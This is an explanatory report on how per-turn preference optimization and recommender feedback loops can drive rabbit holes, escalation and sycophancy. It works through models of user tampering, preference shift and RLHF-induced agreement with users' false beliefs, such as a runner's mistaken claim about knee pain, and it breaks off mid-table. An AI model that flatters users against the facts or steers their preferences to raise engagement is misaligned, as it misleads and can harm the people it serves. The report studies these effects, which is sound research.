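# Per-turn preference optimization and rabbit hole dynamics in conversational AI

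## How feeds and chat models learn from their users

A recommender chooses which existing items, such as videos or posts, a platform shows a user next. YouTube's homepage and the Facebook feed both use one. Large platforms mostly design theirs to favor items the user will probably click on, watch or share. Critics have said for years that this leads some people, one item at a time, toward ever more extreme material, though researchers still dispute how often that happens. Chat models such as ChatGPT write new text, but their developers also tune them on people's reactions, very often to one reply at a time. Can training on approval of single replies produce the escalation that critics attribute to feeds?

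### Rabbit holes and neighboring terms

Some of the disagreement over feeds is about vocabulary. Several things might happen after a viewer watches a beginner's workout video one evening.

After a month, every channel in the viewer's feed might promote the same low-carbohydrate diet, with hosts who add that dietitians are paid by the food industry. The viewer is then in an *echo chamber*, a set of sources that mostly share one outlook and shield it from rebuttal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* reserves the term for communities that actively discredit outsiders, and uses "epistemic bubble" where other voices are merely missing. One good video by a dietitian could supply the missing view in an epistemic bubble, but a viewer in an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss it.

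An echo chamber is a state that a person can stay in for years, whereas rabbit holes and escalation are sequences. In a *rabbit hole*, each step offers more of what the user just took in, whether or not it is more extreme. For example, a workout video may lead to a video about squats and then to a dozen more, the last of which may be as gentle as the first. In *escalation*, each step is more extreme or more intense than the one before, as when a feed moves from a twenty-minute jog to a marathon plan to a hundred-kilometer race. *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an article from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, uses nearly the same example, going from jogging to ultramarathons. Plenty of people would be glad to have such a feed.

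A *radicalization pathway* is escalation that carries a user from moderate to extreme content or belief. The fitness viewer might move from workout tips to lectures on manly discipline, then to channels that preach contempt for women. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) describes the political version of the hypothesis, in which some channels serve as gateways to the far right. A log of watched videos can establish that a user moved to extreme content, but it is weak evidence that the user's beliefs became more extreme.

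This report takes its distinction between a rabbit hole and a radicalization pathway from *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, in which Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) looked for the pathway in recommendations that grew both narrower and more extreme. An earlier version, *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), used "rabbit hole" for a path that ends in ideologically extreme content. This change in definition reversed the team's conclusion about rabbit holes but left its conclusion about a general drift toward extremes much the same.

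In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) define a rabbit hole differently, using four conditions: the viewer follows a recommendation to a video from an "alternative" or extremist channel, that channel is of a more extreme type than the current one, the viewer does not subscribe to it, and the viewer subscribes to no other channel of its type. A single click can therefore count as a rabbit hole, even though watching thirteen squat videos in a row would not. Two research teams using different definitions could observe the same person for an evening and disagree about whether YouTube has rabbit holes, without either having made a mistake.

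Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, argue that the concepts of filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes are too unclear to guide empirical work. They would rather have researchers measure what a user engages with, what the recommender shows and what the user thinks. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent or days active. In the loop they describe, engagement changes what the feed shows, the new items change what the user thinks, and the user then engages differently. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants or believes that the system's own outputs cause. Stray and colleagues question whether a narrow feed is a problem if it causes no such shift. They also point out that a platform's engineers determine only how engagement affects what the feed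 shows, while the rest of the loop depends on human psychology.

### How a feed ranks items

That engineered link has much the same shape on all the big platforms that have disclosed anything about it. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaks. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then cuts what may be millions of remaining items to 500 or so candidates. A slower and more accurate model estimates, for this user and each candidate, the probability of a like, a comment, a share and so on. A formula adds up the estimates, using weights that the company sets:

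$$\text{score} = w_1\Pr(\text{like}) + w_2\Pr(\text{comment}) + w_3\Pr(\text{share}) + \dots$$

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment has a weight of 5, and everything else is ignored. A calm stretching video has a 10% chance of a like from the viewer and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A provocative video titled "Stretching is a lie" has a 6% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21. The provocative video ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it. The formula doesn't measure how extreme a video is. A provocative video gains only to the extent that people respond to it in ways the company has given weight to.

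Real formulas are longer. According to PPC Land, the feed code that X released in January 2026 estimates 15 kinds of action for each post, including blocking, muting and reporting. Platforms also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news, so Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. A final step reorders the list so that one topic or source doesn't fill it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason for this step, which is that less variety may engage people more in the short term but spoil the product for them in the long term.

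Companies keep changing which user behavior they measure. YouTube relied on clicks until it noticed in 2011 that people were clicking on videos with misleading thumbnails and leaving at once, so it added watch time in 2012. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Few people answer, so YouTube uses a model trained on their ratings to predict how everyone else would have responded. X is making a similar shift. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported Musk's statement that the company is developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading.

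A viewer's responses affect later recommendations in two ways. The faster way needs no retraining, because the viewer's history becomes input to the next ranking. On YouTube, the video now playing is the main signal for what to suggest next, while the homepage relies on the longer watch history. YouTube is therefore likely to follow a squat video with another, so a rabbit hole in the mild sense is close to a design feature. The slower way is for engineers to retrain the prediction models on past engagement, so that the responses of millions of people change the estimates for everyone. The engagement data only includes reactions to items people came across, and on a feed, earlier rankings largely determined which items those were. A model can therefore learn little about how the viewer would have responded to a swimming video the feed never showed them.

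### How a chat model learns from preferences

Suppose the same person asks a chatbot, "Should I start training twice a day?" During development, a language model writes two replies to a question like this. One praises the user's ambition and gives a schedule. The other asks about sleep and old injuries and suggests rest days. A human rater picks the better reply.

The developer uses a large number of such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that reads a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score. Training pushes the score of each chosen reply above that of the rejected one. The chat model then writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the chat model can otherwise learn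 to produce odd text that scores well but that nobody likes. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of the field, credits it with large gains in the quality and safety of replies.

Raters finish their work before the chat model is updated. During the update, another model scores the chat model's responses by predicting what raters would prefer, much as YouTube predicts survey answers for users who didn't give any.

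Some developers skip the last stage and don't use the reward model to retrain the chat model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. For each user message, the system generated several candidate replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This selects for approval as RLHF does, but it can only choose among replies that the chat model would have written anyway.

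### One turn at a time

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. *Per-turn preference optimization* means training a chat model to raise the expected approval of its next reply, taking the conversation so far as given.

The reward model usually sees much more than one message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) built each training example from up to ten turns of history, the latest user message, the model's reply, and a label recording whether the user had reacted to that reply with a heart. The history helps to predict the label, but the training doesn't account for how the conversation reached that state or where the reply will take it.

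Suppose the user mentions in the twelfth turn that they have trained for a week on a painful knee, and a rater compares two possible replies. The chatbot's cheerful answers over the previous eleven turns may have helped lead the user to this point, but both replies follow those same answers, so the comparison cannot count against them. It also leaves out the thirteenth turn. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes single-turn preferences as covering only "local" decisions on a shared conversational path, with no comparison to other paths the conversation might have taken. A training objective's *horizon* is the number of future steps it counts, and an objective that counts only the next step is *myopic*. Researchers later built methods that optimize entire conversations, but these need some way of judging a whole conversation.

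Chat models, like feeds, adapt at two speeds. During a conversation, the model itself normally stays the same, but each reply depends on everything said so far, including the model's own earlier replies, so the conversation can drift a long way without retraining. The model has also been trained beforehand on approval data from other people's conversations, which influences every reply. A recommender can escalate only as far as existing videos allow, whereas a chat model can write the next step itself.

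### Whose approval, and in what form

Three kinds of signal can fill the place of "approval" in this procedure, and they come from people in quite different positions.

*Annotator preferences*, the classic kind, come from people a company pays to compare replies according to written guidelines. An annotator can weigh accuracy or safety, and usually has no personal stake in the conversation. Han and colleagues see that distance as a weakness, since expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. But it also protects users, at least when they want to hear that their knee will be fine.

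*Explicit user reactions* are the thumbs, hearts and star ratings that people give during their own chats. The person rating a reply is also the one it flatters or disappoints. Such reactions are rare, and on Meta's assistant about 0.1% of the model's messages received a heart. Hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one to end a chat on a warm note, so a reward model trained on hearts learns mostly from those moments. Because a user normally sees only one reply, the label records whether that reply got a heart, but not whether a better one was available.

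*Behavioral signals* don't require anyone to judge a reply. The developer infers whether the user liked it from what they do next, such as continuing to chat, asking for a different reply, or coming back the following day. This is engagement in the same sense as on a feed, and every message the user sends is a signal. Irvine and colleagues assembled 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and labeled them by what happened next. Their simplest scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote back, and another counted it as unsatisfactory if the user regenerated it. Meta has since used engagement in training social chat models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward models Meta uses to estimate engagement metrics.

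Behavioral labels also make the objective less clearly myopic. Irvine and colleagues could require several further user messages, instead of one, before counting a reply as engaging, and a label based on whether the user returns the next day covers a longer period. The reward model still scores one reply against a fixed history, but the score now carries some information about whether the user stayed for later turns. Someone who keeps writing about their knee until two in the morning may be getting useful advice or arguing with the chatbot, and the simplest of these schemes gives both conversations the same labels.

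## When a recommender's feedback loop escalates in theory

The feedback loop between what a feed shows and what a viewer likes might level off after a week or continue until the viewer watches only one kind of video. Researchers have modeled the loop with equations and simulations to find out which happens. Their models show what conditions viewers and the ranking system would have to meet for the loop to escalate, but not how often real feeds escalate.

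### Interest that grows with exposure

One of the simplest versions comes from a tutorial by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. A number $x$ between 0 and 1 stands for the viewer's opinion, where 1 might mean complete enthusiasm for extreme endurance running. Each recommendation has a position $r$ on the same scale, and the viewer moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward it:

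$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t$$

The recommender shows $r = 1$ to anyone above 0.5 and $r = 0$ to everyone else. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a viewer who starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.84 after ten recommendations, while one who starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.16.

Two people who start out nearly alike end up far apart only because the recommender shows each of them something more extreme than their own opinion. If it matched every viewer exactly, so that $r = x$, no one's opinion would change in the equation. De Pasquale and colleagues assume engagement is proportional to $x \cdot r$, which makes the extreme item more engaging than the matching one for anyone with $x$ above 0.5. They acknowledge that this simplifies real engagement, since people also click on things that offend them. In their simulation, mixing in random recommendations kept opinions away from the two ends of the scale,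 but engagement fell as the share of random recommendations rose.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked a more general question: what happens to a person's interest in an item, or a category of items, if the system keeps showing it? They let interest $\mu$ take any value, positive or negative, and call it *degenerate* if it moves without limit away from its starting point. In the linear case,

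$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

where $b$ is a constant push and $k$ measures how much present interest adds to the next change. Take $b = 0$ and a starting interest of 1. With $k = 0.1$, interest reaches 6.7 after twenty viewings. With $k = -0.1$, which might describe someone who gradually tires of squat videos, it shrinks to 0.12. Leaving aside a case of ever wilder swings, the condition for degeneration is that $k$ is positive.

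Real viewers are less regular, so Jiang and colleagues also proved two theorems for interest that changes partly at random. The first shows that interest will sooner or later pass any limit if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. Even an aimless random walk meets that condition, so this "weak" degeneracy is poor evidence of a harmful loop. Critics of feeds have in mind something closer to "strong" degeneracy, in which interest keeps growing in one direction and never returns. The second theorem derives this from the assumption that a viewer who is already very interested becomes more so, on average, by at least some fixed amount at each viewing. The theorem cannot establish that people behave this way.

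In this model, the recommender affects only how fast a viewer's interests degenerate. Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds, in each of which a system picked five of 100 items. Interests degenerated fastest under a system that knew which items were most self-reinforcing, and second fastest under one that knew the viewer's current interests perfectly. Adding a little noise to the second system's choices sped up degeneration, because it led the system to items that were more self-reinforcing than its existing favorites. Random selection was slowest but still didn't prevent degeneration. A steady supply of new items helped the systems that kept exploring, since they no longer had to show any one item forever.

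The viewer's interest becomes extreme here, but the content may be mild. If someone's feed has shrunk to five channels of gentle stretching, their interest has degenerated in this sense and they are in a rabbit hole. Escalation in the content requires the further assumption that more extreme items are also more self-reinforcing.

### What a longer horizon changes

The system that caused the fastest degeneration in that simulation also maximized long-run clicks. A recommender trained to maximize long-run clicks might therefore find such items on its own, and how far ahead it counts clicks affects whether it does.

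Suppose item A is a jogging video. The viewer clicks on it with probability 0.6, and it leaves them unchanged. Item B is a documentary about a hundred-kilometer race. The viewer clicks on it with probability 0.5, but showing it raises the probability of a click at every later step to 0.9.

| Steps counted | Expected clicks, A each time | Expected clicks, B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
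| 3 | 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3 |

A myopic system, which has a horizon of one step, shows A. A system with a horizon of two or more steps shows B, which earns a tenth of a click less now but makes the viewer more responsive later. Engineers usually discount later rewards, counting each step as a fraction of the one before. Over an endless session, B still has the higher discounted total whenever that fraction is above one quarter.

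The same arithmetic applies if B is harmless, and B could be the first lesson of a guitar course. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that predicts the number of days, out of the next 60, on which a listener will return to an item, on the theory that lasting satisfaction comes from listening habits. Optimizing over a long horizon favors whatever makes people easier to engage later, and both a good podcast and a conspiracy theory may do that.

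In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a case in which the effect is plainly bad. Their recommender offers a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assume that seeing a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

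The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action. It learned to use the first few posts to find out which side the user was on, then to polarize the user with posts from the other side, which the user mostly ignored, and finally to collect clicks from the polarized user. It did this to every user except the centrist. In round numbers, showing only left-wing posts to an unchanged strong-left user yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to reach the maximum, they would earn one click and the remaining twenty posts would earn 15, for a total of 16.

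Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits it if its choices differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Their result depends heavily on the assumed backlash to opposing posts. If those posts moderated people's views or had no effect on them, this particular strategy would lose clicks.

It is also unclear how many real feeds work like this. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning, but in 2026 De Pasquale and colleagues described such recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. *Impatient Bandits* likewise notes that engineers often optimize recommenders for short-term measures. So for most feeds, the behavior of myopic systems is the more pressing question.

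### How a myopic system can drift anyway

A myopic recommender, which maximizes only the next click, may change a viewer's tastes without ever giving up a click now to change them. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of videos at their current level of intensity and 52% of videos one level higher. Watching the more intense video makes that level the new normal, and the same comparison applies again. The recommender will therefore choose the more intense video every time, and after ten small steps its recommendations may have moved from jogging to ultramarathons.

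Escalation continues only if the small advantage recurs at every level. If marathon fans prefer another marathon video to an ultramarathon one, escalation stops there. A longer horizon could protect the viewer in this example. If people at the top level tend to burn out and delete the app, counting later sessions gives the system an incentive not to escalate that far, which a myopic system lacks.

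Retraining can also cause drift. Suppose a model predicts that a viewer will click on race videos 60% of the time, but seeing a few of them has raised the true rate to 62%. After engineers retrain the model on the new clicks, it predicts 62% and shows more race videos, which raises the true rate to 64%. Each update corrects an error, but it uses data from a viewer whom the system has already changed.

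Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, proved this as a theorem. They objected that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated and never say how the system picks them. In their model, a list of numbers $u$ describes the viewer's estimated tastes and a list $x$ describes an item's features. The score $s = u^\top x$ measures how well the two match, and the system converts it into a predicted probability of a positive reaction. The system then picks each item with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, so a high $\beta$ concentrates the feed on the highest-scoring items.

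The viewer's true probability of liking an item is the predicted probability plus a small drift, upward if the item's score is positive and downward if it is negative. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the items vary along every feature, $u$ then grows longer at each update. The only exception is $u = 0$, where the viewer has no tastes at all, and even the slightest preference will grow. In simulations, a higher $\beta$ made the feed concentrate faster on what the viewer seemed to like at the start, and viewers who drifted more readily ended up with more extreme preferences.

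The escalation comes mostly from the model's assumption that a viewer's true preference is always the system's latest estimate plus a little more. Viewers therefore have no tastes of their own for the system to discover. If their tastes were fixed, repeated updates could bring the estimates into line with them, and the process would settle.

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested something close to the idea of gateway content. To represent problematic content, they gave a rare type of item, 1% of the catalog, high values on all 15 features. They then simulated viewers with positive tastes on every feature. The system showed these viewers more and more of the rare items, even when those items made up only 0.1% of the catalog. Ordinary items with similar features acted as a "bridge" to them. But the viewers in this run were the ones who liked the rare items most from the start, so the system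 was finding an existing interest as well as strengthening it.

The same team ran a three-week test on Facebook with about 37,000 people in each group, all of whom had been seeing a lot of borderline nudity. For one group, it multiplied the score of such videos by 0.1. That group saw fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2% more. This suggests that a ranking system can push a kind of content beyond the point where it helps engagement, as a myopic system might. The test doesn't show that the loop had changed anyone's tastes.

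Retraining loops seem to narrow what people watch more reliably than they make it extreme. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each person's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested, regardless of how often people followed the recommendations.

A system designed to be myopic may not remain so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A recommender can do this by changing what people like or which people stay. An incentive to change the data is *present* if doing so would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not pick up on it. Myopia normally hides the incentive because the benefit arrives only later.

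To test whether the incentive stays hidden, Krueger and colleagues used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Ordinary myopic learners defected, as intended. The researchers then trained several such learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. Many of the survivors cooperated. Each learner still optimized only its current reward, but selection favored learners whose earlier moves had led to higher rewards later.

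They found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender, where seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and bored readers came back less often. Selection made predictions more accurate and sped up changes in both the readers' interests and the makeup of the audience. One type of reader typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. An audience can therefore become more extreme because moderate readers leave, even if no individual reader changes.

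Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation. Their result plausibly applies to ordinary product development too. A company that tests several myopic rankers and keeps whichever brings the most visits over a month is also selecting over a longer horizon than any of the rankers optimizes for.

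### Measuring a preference shift

People's tastes change even without a recommender, so a model needs some way to separate the recommender's influence from other causes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) compares the preferences a person develops under a given recommender with those in a "safe" reference case. One reference is the preferences the person started with. Another is the preferences they would have developed if shown random items, a change the paper calls the "natural" shift.

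Write $u_t$ for the preferences a person has at step $t$ under the recommender, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for the reference preferences, and $x_t$ for the item they choose. The size of the shift is then

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The first term is how much the person values the items they chose. The second is how much they would have valued those items with the reference preferences. A large gap means the person enjoys the feed mainly because their tastes have moved toward it.

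Carroll and colleagues then trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one on simulated users. The long-horizon system earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, but the items users chose under it were worth −0.08 by their initial preferences, compared with 1.99 under the myopic system. The myopic system still shifted users' preferences toward the same region of tastes, but less strongly. When the researchers also rewarded the long-horizon system for satisfying the two sets of reference preferences, engagement fell to 5.28, while value by the initial preferences rose to 6.21.

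These simulated users shift their tastes toward what they expect the feed to offer, because it is convenient to want what they will get. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore easier to engage. They say they chose this setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment shows that their measure can detect such a shift, but provides little evidence of how large the shift would be on a real platform.

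The random reference case would count a recommender that reproduced the "natural" shift as safe, but that shift is itself polarizing if real people read mixed evidence as favoring what they already believe. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) modeled this bias and showed that it can polarize a population, whereas a preference for like-minded company does not if people merely average their opinions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reports that Hazla and colleagues later proved that a population with a bias of this kind almost surely polarizes in the long run, even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content.

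### The amplification paradox

The models so far let the viewer's tastes change. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) held them fixed to explain why YouTube's algorithm might favor extreme videos without driving more people to watch them. Automated accounts that follow recommendations tend to encounter more extreme videos, but browsing records suggest that real people mostly reach such videos in other ways.

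The simulation has 600 users spread across the political spectrum and 600 items in five categories, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offers each user 20 items at a time, based on what the ten most similar users have consumed.

In one version, users pick among the 20 items at random, as a simple automated account might. Wherever they start, they see more and more far-left and far-right items. For users who start with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from roughly 13% to 17% over 20 steps. This rise is modest and starts near the category's 12.5% share of the catalog.

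In the other version, users are more likely to pick the items they value more. Those who start in the center then rarely see or choose anything from the extremes. Even users who start on the far right choose no more far-right items than they would if they picked freely from the whole catalog. On average the recommender *deamplifies* extreme items, meaning people consume fewer of them than they would without a recommender. Someone with far-right tastes may still get plenty of far-right content.

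The explanation depends on how few people like an item. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same pattern for a harmless niche such as Japanese carpentry. The explanation would not apply to extreme content with broad appeal, such as a race documentary that most joggers find slightly more exciting than another jogging video. They tried only one set of parameters and compare the model to an existence proof that the two kinds of evidence can both be right. The model is a strong objection to inferring what people watch from what a random clicker sees, but it does not rebut the work of Kalimeris and colleagues or Carroll and colleagues, because the simulated users' tastes cannot change.

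In other models, a user's tastes change, but only up to a limit. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a passive user whose opinion moves toward the recommended content but stays tied to an innate opinion $x_0$. The opinion eventually settles at $\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0$, where $u_0$ is the position of the content and $\eta$ is the weight of the innate opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1, a user who starts at 0.1, sees content at 0.9 and has an $\eta$ of 0.8 ends up at 0.26. If the user notices the drift and gradually clicks less, their opinion returns to 0.1.

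## Why turn-level approval favors agreement, and how agreement compounds

A runner tells a chatbot that knee pain is a sign the joint is getting stronger. A good reply would correct this false belief. A sycophantic reply would congratulate the runner on their progress. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Training on approval of single replies can make the sycophantic reply more likely, and the rest of the conversation may then build on it.

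### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices between pairs of replies into scores. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another reply $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

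Only the difference between the scores matters. If the congratulating reply scores 1.0 and the correction scores 0.5, the formula predicts that raters will pick the congratulation about 62% of the time.

The next stage trains the chat model on those scores. Write $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the probabilities the model gives to replies before this stage, and $\pi$ for its probabilities afterward. The training objective is

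$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, so the second term is the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. A higher $\beta$, the optimization strength, makes straying cheaper. The exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

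where $Z$ is the base model's average of $e^{\beta r}$ and makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealized form, training invents no new replies. It makes replies the base model might already have written more or less common, according to their scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when training raises sycophancy. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

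$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is always positive, agreement with the false belief goes up exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that the base model's agreeing replies tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than its other replies. For agreement to go up on average over a set of prompts, the average of the right-hand side has to be positive.

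Suppose 30% of the base model's replies agree with the runner and the other 70% correct them. Agreeing replies score 1.0, corrections score 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2. Training multiplies the weight of each agreeing reply by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and that of each correction by $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, so the new share of agreement is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 7.39}{0.30 \times 7.39 + 0.70 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54$$

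The model used to correct the runner most of the time, and now it usually agrees. A preference of only 62% among raters was enough to cause this change.

In this example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e \approx 2.7$ wherever they started. If the base model had agreed in 1% of its replies, the trained model would agree in 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues say training barely shifts a base model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, because such a model writes hardly any agreeing replies for training to promote. The shift is small in percentage points, but agreement still nearly triples, and a popular chatbot has a very large number of conversations. The biggest shifts should come on questions where the base model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't. Its replies probably vary more in this way when the subject is a user's business plan or account of a quarrel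 than when it is the boiling point of water.

Stronger optimization doesn't always mean more agreement. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the tenth time. Corrections score lower on average, and with $\beta = 0.5$ training favors agreement. At the stronger setting of $\beta = 2$, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the rest, and agreement falls. A few flattering replies with very high scores could instead increase agreement.

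The same problem affects systems such as Chai's, which generate several candidate replies and send the one with the highest score. If agreeing replies always outscore corrections, the system sends a correction only when every candidate is a correction. If each of four candidates independently has a 30% chance of agreeing, all four are corrections 24% of the time, so the user gets agreement the other 76%.

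### How raters' bias gets into the score

Shapira and colleagues trace a tilt toward agreement in the scores to how raters choose between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices exactly, the average score gap between the two kinds of reply equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement. A 62% preference has odds of 0.62 to 0.38, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.5, the gap in the example.

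Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the fawning replies bring its average log-odds of winning just below zero. Training with a small $\beta$ would then reduce agreement.

Raters might favor agreement because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when users judge replies to their own prompts, as when they tap a heart. They did not test this.

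The researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. Because they had instructed a model to produce both kinds of reply, the test measures what the reward models favor, not how often a chatbot would write such replies unprompted. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, which real training lacks.

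Evidence from the raters' choices is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset using 23 features, then estimated which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

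A larger analysis from Meta separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three datasets and measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose between replies as if the requests were their own, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. It was 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

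The datasets differed most on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where agreement is hardest to defend. For these claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture about people judging replies to their own prompts, but the HH-RLHF crowdworkers also played the user and showed little of this bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They also see a subtler possibility, that raters reward agreement with users who are right and the model learns to agree with users in general.

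So the bias is probably small on average but large in some cases. Even a small bias may matter, because its direction determines whether weak optimization raises or lowers agreement, and a higher $\beta$ can magnify it. OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's sycophantic update in April 2025 on the weight it had given to short-term feedback.

### Why the second turn is different

The theorem covers one reply to a fixed conversation. Suppose the chatbot has congratulated the runner, who writes back, "Great, so I should run on it every day." The conversation now contains the original claim, the chatbot's endorsement of it, and a bolder claim that rests on both. Assume, for illustration, that the base model would agree with the bolder claim 50% of the time, because language models tend to stay consistent with the text so far. With the same scores and the same $\beta$, training raises this probability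 to about 73%.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees at the first turn | 30% | 54% |
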